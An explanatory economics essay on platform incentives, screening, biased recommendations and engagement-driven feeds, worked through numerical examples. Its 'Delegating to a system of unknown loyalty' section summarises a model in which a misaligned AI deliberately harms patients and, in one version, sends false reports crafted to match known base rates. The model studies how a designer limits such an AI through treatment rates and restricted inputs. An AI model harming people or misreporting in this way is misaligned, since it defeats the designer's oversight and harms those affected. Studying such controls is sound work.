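Guarantees are a traditional answer to the problem of bad used cars, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites those offered by professional dealers. A guarantee costs a dealer more if their cars break down more often. The same could apply to a platform that promised 5 to any user who was dissatisfied after a trial. In the earlier example, a trial left a good impression on 80% of users of a serving platform and 30% of users of an engagement-driven one. The promise would therefore cost the serving platform 0.2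 × 5 = 1 per user and the engagement-driven one 0.7 × 5 = 3.5. If offering it brought in an extra 2 per user, only the serving platform would gain from making the promise, so the offer would separate the two types.

A seller can check whether a car starts, but satisfied users could claim to be dissatisfied and collect the money. If half of the satisfied users on both platforms did so, the guarantee would cost the platforms 3 and 4.25, and even a serving platform would no longer offer it for an extra 2 in business. A guarantee also covers only what users can notice, and they can't notice most of the ways a ranking falls short of the best feasible one.

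Giving up a design feature can also work as a test. Autoplay, for example, starts the next video unless the user stops it. If turning it off by default costs a serving platform 0.3 per user and an engagement-driven one 1.5, a label worth 1 per user for platforms that turn it off would separate the types. The difference in cost would shrink if engineers at the engagement-driven platform found another feature that kept people watching just as well.

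A compulsory ban on a feature doesn't sort platforms, because they all have to comply. It also takes the feature away from any serving platform whose users liked it.

### Limiting the permitted choices

Removing options is a standard way to control an agent whom the principal cannot pay by results. Hajiaghayi and Shin (2025), in *Algorithmic Delegated Choice*, trace the theory to the economist Bengt Holmström. In his model, the agent observes a fact that the principal cannot see. The principal announces a set of permitted actions, and the agent picks the one it likes best. The set is a screening device because the agent's choice depends on the hidden fact. Holmström worked out when the best set is a single unbroken range, and showed that the agent should have more discretion the closer its preferences are to the principal's.

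A time limit on an app is a set of this kind. Suppose the right length for a session depends on how much good material there is that evening, which the platform knows and the user doesn't. Suppose the right length is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 60 minutes, and the platform always prefers a session 10 minutes longer than that. Suppose also that the harm to the user grows with the square of the error, so a 20-minute error is four times as bad as a 10-minute one.

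With no limit, every session runs 10 minutes too long. The best limit is 50 minutes. It takes effect on evenings when the right length is more than 40 minutes, and the right length on those evenings averages 50, so the limit is correct on average. If the platform prefers sessions that are 20 minutes too long, the best limit is 40 minutes. If it prefers sessions that are 30 minutes too long, the best limit is 30 minutes, and the platform has no discretion because it would use the full 30 minutes every evening.

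Users also limit what a platform may show, for example by muting a topic or hiding posts from strangers. Hajiaghayi and Shin describe related models in which an agent proposes one option out of many and the principal accepts it only if it meets a published standard. In one of these models, by Jon Kleinberg and Robert Kleinberg, a simple minimum standard gets the principal, on average, at least half of what they would get by seeing every option and choosing the best. This holds only if the principal can check the value of the proposed option, which a user can often do with a song but not with health advice.

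The number of decisions a user hands over also matters. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) proves that a user's willingness to delegate every possible decision requires almost perfect agreement with the agent on values. Delegating one kind of decision can make sense with much less agreement, provided the agent is much better informed or has better options. For example, a user could reasonably let a music app choose the next song but not how late to stay up listening.

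### Delegating to a system of unknown loyalty

Choosing the best time limit in the example required knowing how far the platform's preferences differed from the user's. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) drop the assumption that this difference is known. They study a designer who lets an AI system make decisions without knowing whether the system's objective matches the designer's. For example, a hospital might let the system choose which patients to treat.

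The treatment helps some patients and harms others. Treating a patient who benefits is worth +1 to the designer, treating one who doesn't is worth −1, and leaving a patient untreated is worth 0. Treatment is therefore worthwhile if the chance of benefit is above one half. The designer knows what share of patients in each group (an age group, for example) would benefit, but not which ones. The AI can learn more from further data, such as scans or genetic markers. An aligned AI uses what it learns to maximize the designer's payoff, and a misaligned AI uses it to minimize that payoff.

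The designer has two controls:

- **The treatment rate.** The designer fixes the share of each group that will receive treatment, and the AI chooses the patients.
- **The inputs.** The designer gives the AI only data for which a patient's chance of benefit, given everything in the data, stays between a floor and a ceiling. A floor of 0 and a ceiling of 1 allow data that identify exactly who will benefit.

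Each combination of controls has a best case, in which the AI is aligned and the data are as helpful as the limits allow, and a worst case, in which the AI is misaligned and the data help it pursue its own aims as much as the limits allow. The designer puts a weight η on the worst case and 1 − η on the best case, so a more cautious designer has a higher η.

In the paper's main example, η is 5/8 and 4 in 9 patients would benefit, which is 8 patients in a group of 18.

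| Policy | Patients treated | Best case | Worst case | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the AI and treat nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No limits on data | 8 | +8 | −8 | −2 |
| Floor of 1/3, no ceiling | 3 | +3 | −1 | +0.5 |

With no limits on the data, an aligned AI treats exactly the 8 patients who benefit, and a misaligned one treats 8 of the 10 who don't. Treating fewer patients reduces the best-case gain and the worst-case loss equally. With four patients the payoffs are +4 and −4, and with two they are +2 and −2. The frontier, meaning the set of best- and worst-case payoff pairs that no other policy beats on both, is therefore a straight line with a slope of −1. A designer who puts more than half the weight on the worst case should ignore the AI, and one who puts less than half on it should rely on the AI fully.

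With the floor, the designer can now gain 3 or lose 1. In the best case, the AI can use the data to identify three patients who are certain to benefit, and the other fifteen each have a one-third chance. In the worst case, the AI treats the three least promising patients it can find, but one of them still benefits because of the floor. Fudenberg and Liang show that this combination of floor and treatment rate is the best available when η is 5/8.

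There is no ceiling because data that prove a patient will benefit are useful to an aligned AI but of little use to a misaligned one, which needs data that prove a patient will not benefit so that it can choose a few patients to harm. The advice reverses for groups in which most patients benefit. The designer would treat everyone in these groups by default and wants the AI to pick out the exceptions, so the inputs should have a ceiling and no floor.

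The paper also shows where to rely on the AI at all. For its example of three age groups, its formulas imply the following cut-offs.

| Age group | Share who benefit | Distance from one half | Rely on the AI if η is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–39 | 4/9 | 1/18 | 90% |
| 40–75 | 7/10 | 1/5 | 71% |
| Over 75 | 1/10 | 2/5 | 56% |

As designers become more cautious, they should stop relying on the AI first for the over-75s, where the base rate already gives a fairly clear answer, and last for the youngest group, where the base rate is close to a coin toss. With well-chosen inputs, even a designer who puts 80% of the weight on the worst case should still use the AI for the youngest group, whereas with unrestricted data the limit on that weight was 50%.

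The model has changed a good deal since its first version in September 2025, in which the designer chose only which attributes to reveal (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025). The AI then reported how those attributes related to benefit, and the designer treated everyone whose reported chance of benefiting was at least one half. A misaligned AI could lie as long as its report matched the known base rates. Suppose 4 patients in 10 would benefit, and an attribute splits the ten into a group of six and a group of four. The AI could report that two-thirds of the six would benefit and none of the four, which matches the overall rate. The designer would then treat the six, even if only the four would benefit. Fudenberg and Liang advised revealing attributes that pick out rare groups with a high need for treatment and pooling everyone else. Floors and ceilings appeared only as an extension.

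By April 2026, Fudenberg and Liang had given the designer control of the treatment rate and made the limits on inputs central. If the designer fixes the rate in advance, a misaligned AI can affect which patients receive treatment but not how many. With a rate of 4 in 10, the worst case in the example is −4 instead of −6. The June version shows that replacing the reports with fixed rates never leaves the designer worse off.

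### From patients to posts

In the feed version of the model, 18 posts by strangers take the place of the patients, and 8 of them would be worth the user's time. The treatment rate becomes the number of the 18 that the feed shows. A floor on the inputs means withholding data that would let the ranking identify the posts a user is most likely to regret, such as a record of what the user watches at 2 a.m. and then deletes from their history.

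Some of the model carries over well. Users don't know whether the ranking serves their interests and can't see why it chose each post, and they can count the posts by strangers in a feed more easily than they can judge whether each was worth showing. The result about treatment rates is also relevant to any cap on the number of recommended posts. A cap limits the harm a bad ranking can do, but if the ranking's data are unrestricted, halving the number of recommended posts also halves the possible benefit.

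Powers are divided differently on a feed than in a hospital. A hospital chooses the data and the treatment rate, but the platform controls both on a feed. Users can refuse some tracking or mute some accounts, but a regulator would have to impose any other limits by law.

The worst case is also too pessimistic for most feeds. The misaligned AI in the model selects the patients it can harm most, whereas an engagement-driven platform selects posts that hold attention, with little regard to their quality. Even in the earlier example, where moreish items tended to be less valuable, the platform's top choices were worse than average but not the worst available. Fudenberg and Liang leave partly aligned systems to future work.

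The payoffs also fit badly, though part of the problem is easy to fix. A dull post might harm a user by only 0.2 when a good one benefits them by 1. The paper handles unequal payoffs by moving the threshold, and with these numbers a post would be worth showing if its chance of being good was above one-sixth. The effects of posts on each other are harder to handle. In the model, each treatment has a separate value, but the main harm of a moreish post may be that the user goes on to watch the next twelve.

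The designer in the model also knows the base rates, which a hospital might get from past trials. Nobody has a comparable record of what share of a feed its users would value on reflection. Finally, the model covers a single decision, while a feed makes thousands. Repetition lets users learn which kind of system they have, though they may be harmed while they find out. But a platform could behave well until people trusted it and then change its ranking. The model is therefore more useful for identifying which kinds of limit to consider than for deciding how strict they should be.

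### When the platform screens its users

Screening can also run in the other direction, when the user has the private information and the platform tries to learn it. Mussa and Rosen (1978), in *Monopoly and Product Quality*, analysed a monopolist that sells several versions of a product to customers who value quality differently. The monopolist knows how many customers of each type there are but cannot tell which type each customer is.

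Suppose a video service has two users, Asha, who values each unit of quality at 2, and Ben, who values it at 3. Providing quality q to one user costs q²/2, so an additional unit costs about q. Quality is efficient when the last unit costs what it is worth to the user, so the efficient quality is 2 for Asha and 3 for Ben.

The monopolist would like to charge Asha and Ben the full value of the versions meant for them, which is 4 for Asha and 9 for Ben. But Ben would then buy Asha's version, because it is worth 6 to him and costs 4, leaving him a surplus of 2, while his own version would leave him none.

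So the monopolist has to make Ben's version at least as good a deal as Asha's. If Asha's version has quality q and costs 2q, Ben would value it at 3q and could keep a surplus of q by buying it. The most the monopolist can charge Ben for quality 3 is therefore 9 − q. Its profit from the two of them is:

profit = (2q − q²/2) + (9 − q − 4.5) = 4.5 + q − q²/2

This is highest when q = 1. Asha gets quality 1 instead of the efficient 2, pays 2 and keeps no surplus. Ben gets quality 3, pays 8 and keeps a surplus of 1. The monopolist lowers the quality of Asha's version to make it less tempting to Ben.

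Mussa and Rosen explain why some cut in quality is always profitable. At quality 2, the last unit costs as much to provide as Asha will pay for it, so removing a little of it costs the monopolist almost nothing, while every bit removed lets it charge Ben more. The size of the best cut depends on how many users there are of each type. If there were two users like Ben for each one like Asha, the most profitable q would be zero, and the monopolist would not serve Asha.

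If the monopolist can use data to identify each customer's type and set personal prices, Ben can no longer pass for Asha. Mussa and Rosen show that such a monopolist supplies the same quality as a competitive market would, at much higher prices.

| | Asha's quality, price, surplus | Ben's quality, price, surplus | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 2, 2, 2 | 3, 4.5, 4.5 | 0 |
| Monopoly, types hidden | 1, 2, 0 | 3, 8, 1 | 5 |
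| Monopoly, types known | 2, 4, 0 | 3, 9, 0 | 6.5 |

In this example, personal data improve efficiency, raising the total gain from 6 to 6.5, because Asha gets a better service. But Asha pays the full value of the extra quality, and Ben loses the surplus of 1 that he had because the monopolist lacked the users' private information.

In Mussa and Rosen's model, each user's version has its own cost, but a company can copy or degrade a digital product almost for free once it has made it. Dall'Ara and Sartori (2026), in *Screening in digital monopolies*, assume that the seller pays only for the best version it makes, so it is efficient to give everyone that version. If one payment of q²/2 covered both Asha and Ben, the efficient quality would be 5, because another unit of quality would be worth 2 + 3 to them together. A monopolist that couldn't tell them apart would make a product of quality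 4 and sell it to both for 8 each. With other mixes of customers, it would also sell a degraded version to those who valued quality least.

A good ranking is a product of this kind, since most of the work goes into building it and applying it to one more user takes little more. Giving non-paying users a worse ranking would be almost pure waste. But Dall'Ara and Sartori find that banning degraded versions, while it gets the full version to more people, leads the monopolist to invest less in it. If the seller can see each buyer's type, quality is efficient and users get no surplus, as in the older model.

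### When the price is attention

Most feeds charge no money and show users adverts instead. A platform can still do the equivalent of setting personal prices by showing more adverts to people who will put up with them. Suppose an hour on a platform without adverts is worth 10 to both Asha and Ben, and each advert reduces that value by 1. Asha could spend the hour on something worth 7 and Ben on something worth 5, so Asha will accept up to 3 adverts and Ben up to 5. Each advert earns the platform 0.4.

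If the platform cannot tell Asha and Ben apart, it does best by showing both of them 3 adverts. This earns 2.4, compared with 2 if it showed 5 and lost Asha, and it leaves Ben a surplus of 2. If the platform can use data to tell them apart, it shows Asha 3 adverts and Ben 5, earns 3.2 in total, and leaves neither user any surplus.

Ben loses 2, but the platform gains only 0.8. The platform would have received a money payment in full, but much of the attention Ben gives up is worth nothing to it. The total gain falls from 4.4 to 3.2, so the usual argument that personal prices are efficient can fail when users give attention instead of money. The loss would be smaller if Ben found some of the adverts useful, and personal data may help by making them more relevant.

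Competition protects users in both cases. If Ben can move to a similar app with fewer adverts, the platform has to leave him at least as much surplus as the rival does, however much it knows about him. This protection is weak if Ben's friends and followers are all on the first app.

Users can also do worse than keeping nothing. Mussa and Rosen's customers never buy anything that leaves them worse off, so zero is the least they can end up with. A platform, however, learns how many adverts Ben will tolerate by watching when Ben closes the app, and moreish content can make Ben close it later. If that content keeps Ben watching until there are 7 adverts in the hour, Ben gets 3 from the hour when something else would have given 5. Ben is then worse off than if the app did not exist, even though the platform correctly predicted what Ben would do.

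The data that reveal how much Ben will tolerate also help the platform find better videos. If better recommendations raise the value of the hour from 10 to 12, Ben gains 2 if the number of adverts stays the same and nothing if the platform adds two more. A regulator could apply Fudenberg and Liang's idea of restricting inputs here, by letting platforms use personal data to choose videos but not to decide how many adverts each person sees. The rule would need to cover more than labelled adverts, because a platform could show everyone the same number per hour and still fill Ben's feed with whatever makes it hardest to stop, so that he stays for more hours and sees more adverts.

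## Biased recommendations and the cost of checking them

Without rules on how it uses data, a platform is like an adviser who knows more than the client and earns a commission on each sale. Even users who know exactly how a platform biases its recommendations can have reason to follow them, and can end up no better off than if the platform had told them nothing.

### Persuading a rational user

Suppose 30 of every 100 items are good and worth +1 to the user, while the other 70 are bad and worth −1. The platform can tell them apart, and it gains 1 whenever the user takes any item. Without advice, the user expects to lose 0.4 per item on average, so they take none.

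| The platform recommends | Items the user takes | User's total gain |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0 | 0 |
| The 30 good items | 30 | 30 |
| The 30 good items and 10 bad ones | 40 | 20 |
| The 30 good items and 30 bad ones | 60 | 0 |
| The 30 good items and 31 bad ones | 0 | 0 |

The platform does best by recommending every good item and three in seven of the bad ones. Half of its recommendations are then bad, so a recommended item is worth nothing to the user on average, but the user has no reason to refuse it. The platform sells twice as much as it would with honest advice, and the user gains nothing instead of 30. If the user refuses items when the odds are exactly even, the platform only has to recommend one fewer bad item for the user to accept its recommendations.

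The numbers come from an example in *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), in which a prosecutor chooses how to investigate a defendant. The judge knows that only 30% of defendants are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to win convictions, but still rationally convicts 60% of all defendants.

This works only if the platform can commit to its rule. Once the user trusts the recommendations, the platform would gain by recommending the other 40 bad items. A user who foresaw this would ignore every recommendation, and the platform would sell nothing. Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that commitment is a reasonable assumption in some settings, such as when the law requires disclosure or an organisation follows a fixed scoring procedure. A ranking formula resembles a fixed scoring procedure, except that the platform can rewrite it at any time. Where commitment is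 weaker, their result still gives an upper limit on what the platform can gain by persuasion.

A seller that also sets the price may have no reason to recommend bad items. Suppose a product costs 4 to supply and is worth 10 to half of customers and 2 to the rest, and that customers don't know which group they are in. A seller that recommends it only to the first group can charge them 10 and make a profit of 6 on each, or 3 per customer overall. If it recommended the product to everyone, it could charge only 6, the average value, and would make 2 per customer. The recommendations are honest, but customers gain nothing because they pay exactly what the product is worth to them.

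Peitz and Sobolev (2025), in *Biased recommendations and differentially informed consumers*, show that bias can return when some customers already know what the product is worth to them. To attract these customers, the seller may cut its price below what uninformed customers would pay if its advice were honest. At the lower price, uninformed customers would follow somewhat worse advice, so the seller also recommends the product to some people who value it at less than it costs to supply. If the informed customers instead make a higher price worthwhile, the seller recommends the product too rarely. The operator of a free feed can't profit from users' trust by raising a price, so biased recommendations are one of the main ways it can earn income from that trust.

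### Who checks and who accepts blindly

Users in the persuasion example can't inspect an item before taking it. *Recommendations with Costly Verification* (Gao and Ma, 2026) studies users who can, at a cost. The platform can recommend a risky product, whose value to the user only the platform knows, or a safe one. It earns more if the user takes the risky product, and γ is its income from the safe product as a fraction of its income from the risky one. A user who sees the risky product recommended can accept it, reject it or check its true value. The cost of checking varies between users, since some have more time or know where to look.

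Checking helps the user only when the recommended item is bad, because the user then avoids a loss. The benefit of checking is therefore the average loss per recommendation, a, counting good recommendations as zero. In the persuasion example, half of the recommended items give the user a loss of 1, so a is 0.5. Users who can check an item for less than 0.5 do so and keep only the good ones. The others accept recommendations without checking, as long as the recommendations are not harmful on average.

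If the platform can commit, its best policy is to recommend only the products whose value is above a threshold, which is usually negative. Blind accepters take every bad product it recommends and checkers refuse them all, so the platform earns the same from a slightly bad product as from a terrible one. But the slightly bad product adds less to a, so fewer users have a reason to check.

### Cheaper checking without commitment

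A site that collects independent reviews, for example, makes recommendations easier to check. Whether easier checking improves the recommendations depends on whether the platform can commit in advance to a rule for making them.

Let F(a) be the share of users who can check for less than a. The share who accept blindly is then:

S = 1 − F(a)

A platform that cannot commit looks at each bad product and asks which recommendation would earn more. The risky product sells only to the share S who accept blindly, while everyone accepts the safe one, so a false recommendation pays if S is greater than γ. The platform keeps adding bad products, which raises a and prompts more users to check, until:

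S = γ

If γ is one quarter, this happens when only a quarter of users accept blindly. The average loss a must then equal the 75th percentile of users' checking costs. When checking costs fall for everyone, that percentile falls too, so a has to fall, and the platform has to make fewer false recommendations. This holds for any distribution of costs. The only exception is when costs are so high that more than a share γ of users would accept blindly even if the platform recommended everything. The platform then does recommend everything, and slightly lower costs have no effect.

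A platform that can commit takes into account that each false recommendation makes users more suspicious of the rest. If B is the number of false recommendations as a share of all products, it chooses its threshold to maximise:

extra profit ∝ B × (S − γ)

This is like a monopolist's choice of price, since raising B lowers S. In one of Gao and Ma's examples, product values are spread evenly from −1 to +1, so half of all products are bad, and γ is one quarter. Checking costs follow an exponential distribution, so very high costs are rare. The solutions for two average checking costs are given below.

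| False recommendations, as a share of all products | Average checking cost 0.10 | Average checking cost 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Platform cannot commit | 34% | 22% |
| Platform can commit | 15% | 10% |

Users are better off in both rows when the cost of checking is lower, and at both costs when the platform can commit. Gao and Ma prove that commitment never leaves users worse off, whatever the cost of checking, because a platform that can commit stops adding bad products sooner.

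### How cheaper checking can backfire

With commitment, however, lower checking costs can also make recommendations worse. In this version of the 100-item example, the platform earns nothing from safe products. Checking an item costs 0.25 for 70% of users, the quick checkers, and 1 for the other 30%.

The platform has two sensible strategies. It can recommend the 30 good items and only 10 bad ones, which makes the average loss exactly 0.25, so nobody has a reason to check and each user takes all 40 items. Or it can recommend the 30 good items and 30 bad ones. Quick checkers then check everything and take only the 30 good items, while slow ones take all 60, for an average of 39. The first strategy is slightly better for the platform.

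Now suppose a new review site cuts everyone's checking cost by a fifth, to 0.20 and 0.80. To keep quick checkers from checking, the platform would have to reduce its bad recommendations to 7.5, and each user would take 37.5 items. The platform would still sell 39 with the second strategy, so it switches to that.

| | Before the review site | After |
|---|---|---|
| Bad items recommended | 10 | 30 |
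| Gain of a quick checker | 20 | 18 |
| Gain of a slow checker | 20 | 0 |

Everyone is worse off, including the quick checkers, who now spend 12 on checking 60 items. When checking took enough effort, the platform kept its standards up to win the quick checkers' trust, which also protected the slow checkers. Once the quick checkers would check almost regardless of its standards, the platform had little reason to maintain them.

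Gao and Ma give a precise condition for gradual changes of this kind. Define the defection elasticity as:

ψ = a × f(a) ÷ (1 − F(a))

Here f(a) is the density of users whose checking cost is close to a, so ψ is the percentage fall in blind accepters when a rises by 1%. Suppose that everyone's costs fall in the same proportion and that the platform has a single best threshold, which shifts smoothly. If γ is zero, cheaper checking increases false recommendations exactly when ψ falls as a rises. If γ is above zero, ψ has to fall fast enough:

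% change in ψ per 1% rise in a < −γη ÷ S

The dilution elasticity, η, is the percentage rise in false recommendations that goes with a 1% rise in a.

A falling ψ means that the users who still accept recommendations blindly are increasingly hard to push into checking, because checking would cost them far more than a bad recommendation does. This can happen if a few users have extremely high checking costs, or if the population mixes sophisticated and naive users. The condition does not cover the sudden switch in the review-site example, because that switch comes from comparing two quite different strategies. Gao and Ma find a similar jump in their own two-group example, in which false recommendations rise from 19% to 46% of all products and users' welfare falls by 6%. In their example with a very long tail of high costs, cutting the cost parameter from 0.06 to 0.05 raises false recommendations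 only from 49.1% to 49.7%, because the platform was already recommending nearly every bad product.

The paper has no data on real checking costs, so it shows that a review site could backfire but not how likely that is. The result also assumes that a check reveals a product's true value, so it does not apply to credence goods.

### When users can see the rule

A platform could commit to a ranking rule by making it public, and legal transparency duties might have this effect. Boleslavsky, Jungbauer and Shadmehr (2026), in *Algorithm Transparency and Search Manipulation*, study a shop that earns more from product A than from product B and decides which one a shopper sees first. If shoppers can't see the rule, then in the shop's preferred outcome it puts A first for everybody, and shoppers learn nothing from A's position.

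Suppose B is worth 0.5 to every shopper, and A is worth 1 to the 20% it suits and 0 to the rest. A fifth of shoppers always buy whatever they see first, and looking at the second product lowers the others' gain by 0.2. Half of the shoppers who look at A learn whether it suits them. With a hidden rule, 28% of shoppers buy A, and the average shopper gains 0.34. With a visible rule, the shop puts A first for everyone it suits and for only 58% of the others. Shoppers who see A first and are still unsure about it now buy it without looking further, because first place is a good enough sign that it suits them. The share buying A rises to 48%, but the average shopper's gain rises too, to 0.42, because a third of shoppers now see B first and are right to buy it.

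If A suits only 6% of shoppers, the shop uses first place in the opposite way. It shows B first to everyone A suits and to a few others, so seeing B first becomes a reason to look for A. The remaining 90% see A first although it doesn't suit them. Shoppers who buy whatever comes first now do worse than under the hidden rule, because they never get A when it suits them. A transparency rule can therefore hurt some shoppers even if it works perfectly and every shopper understands the ranking.

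### When bias harms users

So far we have treated the products as fixed, but sellers also respond to bias. In *A Model of Biased Intermediation* (de Cornière and Taylor, 2019), an intermediary owns one of two competing sellers and steers some users to it who would have been better off with the other. The effect of this bias depends on how sellers make money. Payoffs are conflicting if a better deal for users lowers a seller's income per customer, and congruent if it raises that income.

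Price competition is the standard case of conflict, since a lower price benefits the customer but reduces the seller's margin. An ad-funded news site can be a case of congruence, because better articles are worth more to readers and advertisers may pay more to appear beside them.

Bias gives the favoured seller customers it doesn't have to win, so it cares more about income per customer. Under conflict, the favoured seller raises its price. Users are worse off because the intermediary sends more of them to the wrong seller and that seller charges more. Under congruence, the favoured seller invests in quality, which may or may not make up for the poor matches.

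Biased recommendations can help or hurt readers, depending on how much quality costs. Suppose that two news sites compete on quality alone and that all readers rely on the intermediary. A reader who gets the least suitable site loses 1 compared with an ideal match. The intermediary sends its own site an extra 10% of readers who would prefer the other. With one set of costs, its site improves so much that 70% of readers come to prefer it, and the average reader gains 0.03 from the bias. If quality costs two and a half times as much, the site improves only a little, and the average reader loses about 0.01.

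Remedies therefore work differently in the two settings. A duty to give impartial advice helps users under conflict but can hurt them under congruence. Telling users about the bias limits it under conflict, because they would stop following the advice if it stayed as biased. Under congruence, they may keep following the advice even when they know about the bias, because the favoured seller is better. Requiring the intermediary to recommend each seller half the time leaves users worse off in both settings, because each seller is then sure of half the users who rely on advice, whatever it offers them.

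De Cornière and Taylor suggest that many free, ad-funded services have congruent payoffs, but this depends on what advertisers pay for. If they pay for minutes of attention, and moreish content holds people longer, a site may earn more per user from content that is worth less to users. The payoffs then conflict even though the service is free.

### Why a platform may show too few niche sellers

A platform can also bias its recommendations without owning a seller. *Platform-Controlled Search and Distortions in Attention Allocation* (Cai, Gautier and Wolthoff, 2026) models a platform that takes a fixed share of every seller's profit. Niche sellers offer a high-quality product, such as a specialist tool, that only a share x of buyers value. Mass-market sellers offer a lower-quality product that every buyer values. Sellers set their own prices, and the platform decides how many offers of each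 kind a buyer sees.

If a buyer sees only one offer they value, the seller can charge its full value and the buyer gains nothing. If the buyer sees two such offers of the same quality, the sellers compete and the benefit goes to the buyer. The platform earns its money from sellers' profits, so it gains most when buyers see exactly one valued offer, even though buyers need to see at least two to benefit.

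Let m be the average number of niche offers that a buyer sees and values, which is x times the number of niche offers shown. The actual number varies from buyer to buyer according to a Poisson distribution, the standard one for counts of independent events:

chance of exactly one = m × e^(−m)

chance of two or more = 1 − e^(−m) − m × e^(−m)

| Average valued niche offers (m) | Buyers who see exactly one | Buyers who see two or more |
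|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30% | 9% |
| 1 | 37% | 26% |
| 2 | 27% | 59% |
| 4.8 | 4% | 95% |

The share of buyers who see exactly one valued niche offer is highest when m is 1. When m is lower, an extra niche offer mostly reaches buyers who had none and so creates new profit, but when m is higher, it mostly reaches buyers who already had one and makes niche sellers undercut each other. The platform therefore stops adding niche sellers when m is just above 1 and fills the remaining places with mass-market products. These reduce niche profits less, because a niche seller whose only rivals are mass-market products can still charge for its extra quality.

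Looking at more offers doesn't solve the problem. When buyers have time for ten more listings, the platform fills nearly all of them with mass-market products.

### Losses of 63% and 44%

Cai and colleagues estimate how much buyers would lose from this on Amazon's product search and in Google's unpaid search results. They compare the platform's choice with the best choice for buyers, which in both cases is to show only niche offers.

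| | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a buyer values a niche offer (x) | 0.239 | 0.202 |
| Value of a niche offer, if a mass-market one is worth 1 | 8.6 | 11.0 |
| Offers a buyer sees | 20 | 10 |
| Niche offers the platform would show | 4.18 | 5.02 |
| Valued niche offers if all offers were niche | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| Buyers' loss | 63% | 44% |

In the Amazon case, if all 20 offers were niche, 95% of buyers would see at least two that they valued, and the average buyer would gain 0.95 × 8.6, or about 8.1. Under the platform's choice, almost every buyer sees at least two offers of some kind and gains at least 1. But only 26% see two valued niche offers and gain the extra 7.6, so the average gain is 1 + 0.26 × 7.6, or about 3.0, which is 63% lower. Roughly half of the loss comes from buyers missing niche products that would have suited them, and the rest from higher prices.

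The figure for x on Amazon is two percentages multiplied together. In 2008, 36.7% of Amazon's book sales were of titles that ordinary bookshops didn't usually stock. In a public set of Amazon searches, 65.2% of the pairs of search and product were exact matches. The Google figure comes from a public benchmark for search engines, in which human assessors rated 4,167 of 20,646 pairs of query and passage as relevant. The number of offers for Amazon is the average number of products assessed per search in the set of Amazon searches, and for Google it is the number of results on the first page.

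Cai and colleagues assume, without data, that the relative value of a niche offer equals x^(−1.5), so that products with narrower appeal are worth more to the people who want them. They say that no direct estimate of the exponent exists. The results are only moderately sensitive to this assumption. Their formulas give losses of 58% for Amazon and 37% for Google with an exponent of 1.2, and 68% and 51% with an exponent of 2.

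A bigger reason for doubt is that none of the data describe how many niche products Amazon or Google shows, though field studies of steering in shops can examine this. In the model, that number comes from assuming that the platform cares only about sellers' profits, so 63% is the loss if Amazon behaves that way, not evidence that it does. The estimates of x are also rough, because they use the share of past sales that were niche books in place of the chance that a shopper will value a particular niche listing. Google fits the model even less well, because most sites in its unpaid results neither charge the searcher nor pay Google a share of their profits.

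### Buyers who can leave

Both figures also assume that buyers are captive, meaning that the same number use the platform however little they gain from it. Cai and colleagues then drop this assumption and let people join only if the platform offers them more than their next-best option. The platform's income is now:

income ∝ number of buyers × sellers' profit per buyer

Showing more niche offers lowers the profit per buyer but attracts more buyers. How many the platform shows depends on the participation elasticity, which is the percentage rise in the number of buyers when the gain to each buyer rises by 1%. If this elasticity is the same at every level of gain, the model's formulas imply the following for Amazon.

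| Participation elasticity | Valued niche offers per buyer | Loss per buyer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (captive) | 1.0 | 63% |
| 1 | 1.8 | 38% |
| 2 | 2.3 | 25% |
| 19 or more | 4.8 | 0% |

If buyers are even modestly willing to leave, much of the loss disappears, but removing all of it would take an implausibly strong reaction for Amazon and an elasticity of about 1.1 for Google. Google has less profit to give up because its page shows only ten results, and the best selection for buyers includes, on average, two niche offers they value. Cai and colleagues don't estimate the elasticity for either company, so the true loss in their model could be anywhere between zero and the captive figure for Google, and is probably somewhat above zero for Amazon.

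Dissatisfied buyers who leave put pressure on the platform to improve its recommendations, while those who scroll further mostly give it more places to fill with mass-market products. This gives platforms a reason to make leaving harder. Cai and colleagues suggest that buying potential rivals can have that effect, citing Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. The model assumes that people know how much they would gain before they decide whether to join, so it leaves out buyers who stay because they can't tell what they are missing.

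## When engagement is a poor measure of what users want

In the models so far, platforms harm users because they profit from it. But even a platform that wants only to make its users better off has to find out what they want, usually by watching what they do. In this case the users hold the hidden information, and their behaviour may give a false impression of it.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, compares the platform to a party host. A guest empties a bowl of crisps, so the host refills it, although the guest was hoping someone would take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it might have been right, but the host would have seen the same empty bowl.

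### Two selves in one session

The model follows a user through a feed, one item at a time. It treats the user as two selves, one impulsive and one reflective, and uses four quantities:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self, for as long as that self still wants content.
- W is the opportunity cost, meaning what the user could have gained elsewhere in the time an item takes.
- q is the span, the probability after each item that the reflective self still wants more. Once it has had enough, the remaining items in the session are worth nothing to it.
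- p is the moreishness, the probability after each item that the impulsive self goes on to the next one before the reflective self can decide.

A session has up to two phases. While the reflective self still wants content, the user gains v − W per item, and this phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average. After that, the user would like to leave but can do so only when an item fails to draw the impulsive self on. This adds p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs the user W. Adding the two phases gives:

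expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

"Utility" here means the user's net benefit as the reflective self judges it. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, knowing roughly what will happen next, so the user does not visit if the expected utility is negative.

Let W be 1 and v be 2.

| Span (q) | Moreishness (p) | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Utility |
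|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 5/6 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

In the first four rows, as the platform makes its content more moreish, sessions double in length and the user's benefit falls from 5 to 0. If the content becomes any more moreish, the user quits. The platform's engagement figures would therefore improve steadily until the user left, which may be why some people delete an app they had been using heavily.

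In the last row, sessions average 10 items again, this time because the user wants content for longer. The user gains 10 instead of nothing, but the platform sees the same average.

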